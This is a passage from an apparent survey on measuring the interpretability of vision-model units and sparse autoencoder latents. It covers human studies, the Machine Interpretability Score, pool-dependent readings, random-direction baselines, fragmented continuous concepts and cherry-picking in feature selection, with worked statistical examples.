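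People can thus match a new photograph to a grid quite well and still be poor at saying which part of it the unit responds to. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed to the most important patch in every reference image, didn't help more than the others. Performance varied a lot between channels. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and scored below chance on another. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters, so a finer test might show a larger benefit. But their results don't support the idea that people learn more about causes from synthetic images.

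### Nine models and 767 units

All of this evidence came from a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the forced-choice experiment on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million captioned images.

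The study tested 767 units, chosen by randomly drawing a layer and then a unit within it. About 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers completed 133,310 trials, of which 76,000 passed the checks for attention and effort. The responses are public as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset, which records each choice with its confidence rating and reaction time.

With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Assuming people either recognised the answer or guessed, they recognised it in about 60% of trials. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1, although their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Neither larger models nor more training data helped. People did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in every model where Zimmermann and colleagues compared them.

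Scores varied far more between units within one model than between the models' averages. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to understand units whose activation is concentrated in one place, or units that are rarely active. Neither property had a meaningful relation to the scores. The second result is relevant to SAEs, which are trained to have rarely active latents. In ordinary networks at least, being rarely active did not by itself make a unit easier to understand.

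### What happens with less extreme images

The 80% depends heavily on how the query images are chosen. In the main experiment, a unit's strong reference and query images all came from its top 200 among the roughly 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set, or about one image in 6,400. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions, but drew the strong query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. They kept the reference images as extreme as before.

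Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, from the top images to the 99th percentile, and kept falling after that. With synthetic reference images, the first step alone brought people's accuracy close to chance. The paper describes the fall as "drastic" but shows its size only in a chart.

An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do, but about 12,800 images in the training set activate it even more. The grid taught people mostly about the few hundred images at the very top, and they could apply much less of what they learned to the thousands just below.

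This test might not be fair if the top images were a special group for which the unit behaved differently. To check, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 units from InceptionV1. Each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. That makes a special group less likely, though a unit with several overlapping meanings could also produce a smooth curve. People may do worse on the harder versions partly because the two query images are closer in activation. In the 2021 covering experiment, people also tended to do worse when the difference was small.

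Units that were easy in the main experiment were not always easy in the harder ones. A high score with extreme images is therefore a poor guide to whether people understand a unit across more of its activation range.

### The part played by the weakest images

Even the scores for extreme images may overstate what people learn from a grid of top images, because a participant can find the right answer by elimination. If the reference images that activate the unit least all show corn and one query image also shows corn, the other query image is probably the right one, whatever the unit detects.

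Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the weakest reference images help people. They kept those images but replaced the strongest ones with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, though they should have been at chance if the weakest images didn't help. Borowski and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect in their trials without reference images, because those trials left out the weakest images too.

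The two models have different baselines, which makes their scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But according to Colin and colleagues, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own, so the order reverses. A three-point difference between models in this kind of experiment therefore can't be taken at face value.

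Elimination should matter less for SAE latents, because the images at the bottom of a latent's ranking are usually an arbitrary selection of those that don't activate it. Scores for latents and ordinary channels therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the procedure is the same.

### Replacing the human judge

The 2023 study cost about $12,000. Testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would have cost about $25,000, which is too expensive to repeat for every new model. Since the task is to decide which images look alike, a program that measures image similarity can attempt it in place of people.

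*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by their activations in a trained network, to choose between two query images. The program finds each query image's closest match among the nine strongest reference images, then chooses the query image with the better match. In early layers of ResNet-50, agreement with the choices of people in the IMI dataset reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was weaker in later layers.

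Klindt and colleagues also defined a simpler score, the *interpretability index*, the average similarity between a feature's top five images. They preferred it because the simulated participant was often right on every trial, so its accuracy couldn't separate good features from very good ones. Directions that they found by clustering an early layer's activity scored higher on this index than single neurons did. But the index involves no prediction about new images, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that even random directions can have top images that resemble one another.

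In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a closer substitute for the human participant, the *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS). They used DreamSim, a newer similarity measure that had learned from human judgements of which images look alike. Let $E^{+}$ be the strongest reference images and $E^{-}$ the weakest, and let $q^{+}$ and $q^{-}$ be the strong and weak query images. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query image and a set of references. The program computes how much more each query image resembles the strong set than the weak set:

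$$\Delta_{+} = s(q^{+}, E^{+}) - s(q^{+}, E^{-}), \qquad \Delta_{-} = s(q^{-}, E^{+}) - s(q^{-}, E^{-})$$

It then turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly $p$ moves away from 0.5. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different images.

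Suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while the weak query image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45 to the same sets. Then $\Delta_{+} = 0.3$ and $\Delta_{-} = -0.1$. The difference is 0.4, so $p$ is above one half. If both query images resembled the two sets equally, $p$ would be one half, the same as for a person who guesses.

The scores match the human ones well. Across units in the IMI dataset, the correlation is 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that a perfect measure could reach given the limited number of human answers per unit. Across the average scores of whole models, it is 0.98. With LPIPS, the similarity measure that Klindt and colleagues used, the correlation for single units falls to about 0.5, but for model averages LPIPS does as well as DreamSim.

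Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units that the score predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest. They then recruited 236 people, who did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. This is better evidence than the score's match with existing data, because the predictions were made before the people were tested.

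The MIS probably shares the weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-} = \big[s(q^{+}, E^{+}) - s(q^{-}, E^{+})\big] + \big[s(q^{-}, E^{-}) - s(q^{+}, E^{-})\big]$$

The second bracket contains only the weakest reference images. If the strongest images carried no information, the first bracket would be close to zero, but the second could still raise the score above one half. A close match with human scores doesn't rule this out, since the people in the IMI dataset could also have relied on the weakest images.

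Because the score is easy to compute, Zimmermann and colleagues could calculate it for more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores per model range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 has the highest. Models that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between models comes from how many very hard units they have.

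Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Before training, its average score was already above 0.5, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the classifier improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. The untrained network's score shows that people or programs can match a unit's images above chance even before the unit has learned anything.

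### Studies of sparse autoencoder latents

The same study was an early comparison of SAE latents with ordinary units. SAEs made little difference in one layer of InceptionV1, where the original channels had an average MIS of 0.912 and the SAEs scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. They helped more in a ResNet-50 layer whose original units were harder to read, with an average of 0.854. There, an SAE with ten times as many latents as the layer had units raised the average to as much as 0.922.

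Several later studies test whether people think a feature's top images belong together. In the user study of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, three annotators compare two grids of 16 images and choose the one more focused on the same thing. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) shows people a neuron's top 20 patches and asks whether they see one theme, two, three or more, or none. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the display secretly mixes patches from two neurons. Other studies could adopt this useful control, which shows whether people can spot a mixture.

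*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) showed eight colleagues and relatives the top images of one dictionary item and asked which of two other sets resembled them more. Their choices agreed with the benchmark the study was meant to check, though the paper adds that this doesn't prove every feature has the meaning it appears to have. All these experiments measure whether grids look coherent or alike, and none tests whether people can predict a latent's activation on a new image.

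*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* asks people to predict activations. Its 21 initial participants looked at five top images for a latent, with the activation of each patch shown, and wrote down what they thought it detected. For ten more images, five from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random, they then predicted whether the activation in each of 16 cells would be low, medium or high. This task is much more demanding than a choice between two extremes, and it includes ordinary images. But the study covered only two latents, one for bare branches and one for water, and these took people 25 minutes on average.

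The largest study of latents so far is the main experiment of Colin and colleagues, which analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four were general-purpose models: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned to match images with text. To choose latents that matter to each model, they selected the three that contributed most to its classification of each of 559 ImageNet photographs.

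For every latent, people saw a synthetic image and nine top-activating photographs with heat maps. In one task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task involved choosing between two images, so people couldn't rely on elimination.

Colin and colleagues scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph. They found the percentage of the map's pixels that were less active than the clicked spot, then rescaled it so that the map's average activation scores 50 and its highest scores 100. For example, if the average activation is higher than 70% of the pixels and the clicked spot is higher than 85%, the click is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 75. The rescaling makes scores comparable between latents that are active in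 one small spot and latents that are active over a wide area.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between a description and the top images. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
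| Labelled images, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Labelled images, base size | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People learned something about the latents of every model, since all the location scores are well above 50. But the four general-purpose models did worse than the classifier of the same size on location, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and how well the models perform on other tasks. With only six models, a correlation has to be about 0.8 to be significant, so this doesn't contradict the negative correlation across 835 models. Latents that were active in a small area tended to be easier for people to understand.

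The location scores rely on a heat map, which is only an estimate of where the latent responds. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps made with a different method, the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but they located these least accurately and agreed least about what they meant.

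## What the strongest images do not show

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so a grid of nine shows 0.0007% of it. If a feature activates on 1% of the images, or 12,800, the grid shows about 0.07% of those. The nine images are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and it can behave differently on the rest.

Suppose a feature activates strongly on dogs and moderately on wheels. Of the 12,800 images that activate it, 8,000 show dogs, with activations from 6 to 10, and 4,800 (37.5%) show wheels, with activations from 2 to 4. A grid of the top nine images will show only dogs, and so would a grid of 60, because the first wheel is at rank 8,001. Someone who saw only the grid would probably conclude that the feature responds just to dogs. If they switched it off to make a model ignore dogs, they would also change how the model handles cars and bicycles.

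Nine images picked at random from the 12,800 would have only about a 1.5% chance of including no wheels. Gorton's display, which uses random examples from ten equal intervals, would show the wheels in the third and fourth.

### Weaker activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the activation range of each channel they examined into eight intervals and counted the object classes in each. One channel near the end of ResNet-50 responded to skis, snowmobiles and sleds at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Earlier programs for describing neurons had identified only the snow. Another channel responded to birds over most of its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels, so its top images would make it seem more selective than it is.

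Weak activations might not matter if they had little effect on the network's answers. To check, Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and prediction error on each of 50,000 images. For each channel, they then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated it most.

| Images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
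|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, each of the top 15 images contributes more than eight times as much to the effect as a typical image, but there are so few of them that together they account for only about 0.25% of it. More than two thirds of the effect comes from images outside the top tenth. The shares would probably be different for SAE latents, because a latent is exactly zero on most images. Setting it to zero there changes nothing, so its whole effect comes from the images where it is active.

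*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a program that names neurons automatically. For some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks, it also shows random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The names fit the top 0.1% well, but the other two groups contained quite different things that were only slightly related to the names. This is partly unavoidable because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, which is 0.1% of the set. Even a perfect detector of one class would run out of examples after the top 0.1%, and the next images may only be the closest ones left. Still, a person who knows only the top images has little idea of what comes next, which fits with the sharp fall in people's accuracy on less extreme images.

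### Images that contain the concept but don't activate the feature

A feature that detects dogs should activate on dogs and stay inactive on everything else. A grid of its strongest images, however large, can show that those images contain dogs, but it leaves out the dogs that failed to activate the feature, because they are at the bottom of the ranking. In the example above, the pool could contain another 100,000 dogs with an activation of zero, and the grid would be exactly the same. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to studies that ask people only whether a description fits the top images.

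Finding the missing images requires labels for the whole pool. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used ImageNet's labels to examine more than 5,000 units in AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012. Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images showed the same thing. By that standard, one unit was an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of its 60 strongest images showed monarchs.

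But there were 1,241 monarchs among the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The top 60 included fewer than 5% of them, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. A lower cut-off would catch more butterflies, but it would also let in other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a score called *informedness*:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

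Recall is the share of monarch butterflies above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of other images below it. The score combines the two, so that a perfect detector gets 1 and one that ignores the image gets 0. The unit scored 0.82 at its best cut-off, yet more than 99% of the images above that cut-off were not monarchs, because monarchs are only 0.17% of the photographs. If a tenth of the other images pass the cut-off, they outnumber the monarchs by almost 60 to 1.

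The 99% figure is harsh, because informedness ignores how rare the class is, and a stricter cut-off would let in fewer wrong images. Gale and colleagues therefore also counted how many images of a class activated a unit more than any image from another class. Even for the best unit, whose class was again the monarch, only 8% of the class's images did so. They concluded that none of the units they tested was an object detector. They think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown visual property that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If so, "monarch butterfly" is the wrong interpretation of the unit, even though it fits 59 of the top 60 images.

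Gale and colleagues found a different fault in supposed bus detectors from two other networks, InceptionV1 and VGG-16. An automatic method had labelled these units by comparing their activation maps with images in which people had marked the objects. Gale and colleagues ran the units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them labelled as buses. Each unit responded to almost all the bus photographs, but also to between 22% and 97% of the others. At least 40 of each unit's top 100 images were not labelled as buses. For one unit, none of the top 100 was, although the four example images on the method's website included a bus. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene with a bus in it could be counted as a mistake, but that is unlikely to explain so many mistakes.

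The units can still be related to buses or butterflies despite these results. On average, buses activated the bus units far more than other images did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many units that match concepts nobody had taught the network, such as trees. A unit can carry useful evidence about trees and still be a poor tree detector by itself, since the network can combine it with hundreds of others. It is a mistake to conclude from a consistent grid that the unit's activation alone is enough to tell whether the object is there.

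### Different pools, different meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that a reading can depend on the pool. The researchers studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and searched four pools of text for the sentences that activated a neuron most. The pools held 624,712 sentences in all, from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

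In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles or that form of question. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The model was the same each time, yet each of these pools gave a clear reading that was unrelated to the other two. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four pools.

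Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes:

- **The pools cover different kinds of sentence.** A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activity which pool a sentence came from. The search can return only what is in the pool, so each pool gives the most active sentences of its own kind.
- **Similar sentences are close together in BERT's activity.** If one sentence about a song activates a neuron strongly, others like it probably do too. The top ten then share a topic, even if the neuron doesn't track that topic anywhere else.
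- **People see patterns too readily.** The six annotators differed a lot in how often they found one, from about 0.6 patterns per set of sentences to 1.6.

A few odd sentences also turned up repeatedly. In the Quora pool, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top tens. But the effect remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them, and even when they removed the farthest 10%.

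Some of what the neurons represented held in every pool. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single pool. It was true of 1.9% in all four pools, which is still far more than chance would produce. These more general meanings are hard to find in a list of top sentences, because a sentence has many properties and the top ten may share one that has little to do with the neuron.

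The first two causes can also apply to images. Photographs of birds, food and streets differ in kind, and vision models respond similarly to similar images. The top images for a fur feature might be mostly dogs in ImageNet, which has many breeds, and mostly coats in a clothing catalogue. In PatchSAE, one set of images supported reading a latent as hockey, but the latent's top images in a set of flower photographs had no clear connection with hockey. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the illusion in images, but their figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron comes from BERT and doesn't show how common the problem is in vision models.

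Searching several pools is an easy precaution, and it helps to compare the activations as well as the pictures. If dogs activate the feature at 10 and coats at only 2, the coats may just be the closest match in the catalogue. In BERT, the ranges of the ten highest activations in two pools overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a combined search would have returned sentences from only one pool and missed the second reading.

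### Random directions

If a model responds to similar images with similar activity, almost any direction in that activity should have top images that look alike. Szegedy and colleagues found this for random mixtures of units in vision models, but they judged the images by eye and didn't count how often a random direction looked meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues did count, using the language model BERT. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a direction's top ten or a random selection.

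| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

The top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random sentences do, so the annotators weren't imagining the themes. But the top sentences for random directions had as much in common as those for neurons. A theme in the top ten is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

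Some directions are still better than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that some directions in language models correspond to properties. For example, subtracting the direction for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". A random direction is a mixture of many such directions, and its top images may come from whichever part of the mixture is strongest in the pool. To show that a feature is better than a random direction, a researcher has to give random directions the same test and compare the scores. For SAEs, the corresponding control is a dictionary with random weights.

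### One concept across several latents

A correct reading can also describe only a fragment of what the model represents. Many visual properties vary continuously, such as the direction a curve faces or the angle from which a surface is lit. An SAE has to describe such a property with separate latents, and each latent may cover only a small part of the range.

In an invented example, suppose a model represents the orientation $\theta$ of a curve by two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so that all the orientations lie on a circle. An SAE latent that points at angle $\varphi$ might have the activation

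$$a = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta - \varphi) - 0.9\big)$$

This is above zero only when the curve is within about 26 degrees of $\varphi$, so it takes at least seven latents to cover the circle. The top images for each latent will show curves at almost exactly the same angle. Describing one latent as "curves that open upward" would be accurate, but the grid doesn't show that there are at least six others or that all of them together describe one property.

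Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that this happened with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. SAE latents fill most of the gaps, but each latent also covers only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues instead trained a dictionary of *blocks*, each a small group of directions that are active or inactive together. A block gives several numbers for each patch. Their overall size shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show where the patch lies on the continuum. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation.

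They also trained blocks on DINOv3. One block covered a range from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets, and another covered rabbit faces, with the eyes and the nose in different regions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

Part of the support comes from artificial data that Fel and colleagues built from known continuous shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This shows that blocks work well if concepts are continuous shapes, but it can't show that they are, because the data was made that way. A more informative comparison used DINOv3's own activity, and found that blocks of two to four dimensions took fewer bits than single directions to describe it to a fixed accuracy. Fel and colleagues still treat the continuous shapes as a hypothesis about the model.

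Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same fragmentation in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. Its SAE latents divided up continuous concepts such as years and days of the week. Among the latents for years, some tracked the decade, while others tracked the last digit and became active once every ten years. Someone who looked only at a last-digit latent might take it for a numeral detector and miss its part in representing dates. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting single directions can suggest a meaning that isn't there.

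An auditor may wrongly take an inactive latent as evidence that an image lacks a feature. If a latent for upward curves is inactive, the image may still contain many curves at other angles. Switching that latent off would remove only part of the model's information about curves.

### Synthetic images

Synthetic images don't come from a pool, so they avoid the problem that BERT's neurons illustrate. But a network may not process them the way it processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. The researchers made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activity it caused in earlier layers with the activity from photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same class and 0 for photographs of different classes.

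The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more like the synthetic crocodile than like photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose in the last third, but some rise was inevitable because the program had optimised the image for a unit at the very end. A synthetic image can therefore activate the right unit through different intermediate processing than photographs do, so it is a poor guide to how the network recognises a real crocodile. The test covered one network and one older method of synthesis, and newer methods that stay closer to the statistics of photographs might do better.

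The same work found that 0.2% to 0.7% of the channels in three ResNet-family networks never activate on any image in ImageNet's training set. The synthetic images made for these channels have patterns as rich as those for other channels, and a viewer can't tell the two kinds apart. A grid of photographs with the activations printed on it would reveal such a channel, because every number would be zero.

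People who control a network can also alter it so that images meant to show what its features detect are misleading, with little or no effect on how it classifies ordinary photographs.

Finally, *Don't trust your eyes* proves that an extreme example reveals very little about a feature unless one already knows a lot about how the feature behaves. Take two functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1, $f(x) = x^{10}$ and $g(x) = x^{0.1}$. Both rise steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.93. Someone who saw only the two extremes couldn't tell which function they had, or even whether the value in the middle was closer to the top or the bottom. The proof extends this to neural networks in general. It limits what anyone can guarantee, but real features are often more regular than the worst case, or people couldn't predict the activations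 of new images as well as they do. Still, a researcher can't tell how regular a particular feature is from its strongest images alone, and has to look at the others.

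## Which features get shown, and the problem of cherry-picking

Even a well-made grid describes only one feature, and most papers have room for only a few grids out of thousands. Suppose an SAE has 32,000 latents and only 1% of them have coherent top images. Those 320 latents are enough to fill 26 figures with 12 grids each. A reader who saw one of these figures couldn't tell whether 1% or 99% of the latents were coherent.

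Cherry-picking means choosing examples because they look good and treating them as representative of the rest. Researchers can do it unintentionally, since someone who scrolls through hundreds of image grids will mostly remember the striking ones.

### Where selection enters

Before a reader sees a labelled grid, someone has chosen the training run, the layer, the feature, the image pool, the images in the grid and the wording of the label. Each choice can make features look more readable than they are.

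Researchers usually train several SAEs with different settings and keep one. *Case Study* (Daujotas, 2024) describes an SAE with 81,920 latents, trained on the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for whole images. Daujotas knew of no good measure of an SAE's interpretability, so he compared training runs by sampling their feature displays, which were pictures that an image generator made with a latent turned up strongly. This was a sensible way to choose an SAE for editing images, the project's aim, but it makes the chosen run's displays poor evidence of how interpretable SAEs usually are.

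When a researcher compares several SAEs and picks the one that scores best, luck alone can make it look better than it is. Suppose ten SAEs are equally good, each with 60% coherent latents, and the researcher looks at 20 random latents from each. The best of the ten samples will contain 15.3 coherent latents on average, or 76%. To get a fair figure, the researcher has to draw a new sample from the chosen SAE. Even that figure describes only one SAE. *Position* (2025) argues that if features change from one training run to the next, people have to find and label them again each time.

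The choice of layer also matters. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), most earlier SAE studies of vision transformers concentrated on late layers and showed few examples. When its raters judged latents from every layer, they generally found the early and late ones easier to interpret than the middle ones, some of which represented things like the space between two objects or a vanishing point. A paper that showed only late layers would therefore leave out the latents that are generally hardest to interpret.

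Papers often describe their choice of features less clearly than the rest of their method. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) trains SAEs on a model that detects faked images. It reports that "certain" latents clearly correlate with known kinds of artefact, and leaves a full labelling to later work. The word "certain" leaves the number of latents unclear.

The pool limits which features can appear. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which scores automatic descriptions of a language model's latents, notes that the choice of texts determines which latents it can score, which causes a small selection bias. Similarly, a latent for snow cannot be shown if the pool contains no images of snow.

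A few images chosen for a grid can suggest a meaning that the full ranking doesn't support, as with one of the supposed bus detectors that Gale and colleagues checked.

Finally, the label chosen for a feature can mislead readers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* describes one latent as responding mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the engine region. All 50 of its strongest patches come from Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" fits every patch, while "rear landing gear" fits only most of them. A reader who saw only the label "rear landing gear" would think the latent detected a part. The study reports both facts and notes that its labels are approximate.

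### How much a random sample can show

If researchers draw latents at random, even a small sample gives some information about the whole dictionary. Suppose they look at 20 latents and judge 14 of them coherent. The share in the sample is 70%, but the share in the dictionary could be higher or lower. A common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

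Here $n$ is the number of latents in the sample, $\hat p$ is the share judged coherent, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $n = 20$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the centre is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Larger samples narrow it slowly:

| Latents sampled | Judged coherent | 95% interval for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
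| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

The size of the dictionary hardly affects how informative a random sample is, so 20 latents are about as informative for a dictionary of 32,000 as for one of 3,000. But a sample that small can't rule out much. If none of the 20 is coherent, the confidence interval for the share of coherent latents runs from 0% to 16%, so a dictionary of 32,000 could still contain more than 5,000 of them.

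The interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the judges. Coherent top images are also weak evidence on their own, since random directions can have them too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work in which even SAEs trained on random models gave interpretable features, so a result of 70% means little without a baseline.

### Choosing the strongest latents

The aircraft study states its selection rules, so readers can work out what each one allows them to conclude. Its SAE has 8,192 latents and describes a late layer of a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. For each latent, the study finds the 50 patches in the test photographs that activate it most. It then ranks the latents by their mean activation over those patches and keeps the top 100.

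Anyone with the same SAE and photographs would get the same 100 latents, whatever they looked like. Counting the coherent ones would fairly measure how common they are among the most strongly active 1.2% of the dictionary. The count would be weak evidence about the other 98.8%, since strongly and weakly active latents may differ in how readable they are.

From these, the study chooses eight latents that look interpretable and cover various parts, including cockpits, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Choosing them this way makes the examples more varied, but it also means they can't show how common interpretable latents are. The study acknowledges that the eight may not represent the dictionary.

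It then tests them in two ways, using only each latent's 50 strongest patches. Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed the classifier's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random region of the same photograph. Setting the latent to zero across the whole image never changed the answer, and lowered the classifier's score for the correct class by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.503 for blurring.

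The failure is more informative than the success because of how the latents were chosen. They were readable and strongly active, and the study tested them where they were most active, so they were good candidates for having an effect. If even these do little by themselves, the classifier probably spreads its evidence over many latents, as the study suggests. The success with blurring is less informative because a random region may contain more sky or tarmac than the region a latent picks out. In that case, any latent that responds to aircraft rather than background would appear to pick out an important region.

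For comparison, the study also sets a random latent to zero, which has almost no effect. But a random latent is probably already inactive on the image, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use another latent that is active on the same patch.

### Choosing by concept coverage

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) use SAEs to improve CLIP's image classification. To see what the latents respond to, they use CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as throat colour. They look for the latents with the highest *concept coverage*, which is how consistently one concept appears among a latent's top-activating images. They show two of the dictionary's 3,072 latents, numbers 511 and 3067.

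This rule selects the best cases, so it can support the claim that such latents exist but not a claim about the dictionary as a whole. Even the best cases need a further test, because some will arise by chance. Suppose there are 300 attributes, each present in 30% of the photographs, and every latent's top ten images are a random selection. The chance that all ten share a given attribute is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. With 3,072 × 300 = 921,600 pairs of latent and attribute, about five pairs would have perfect coverage even though no latent detected anything.

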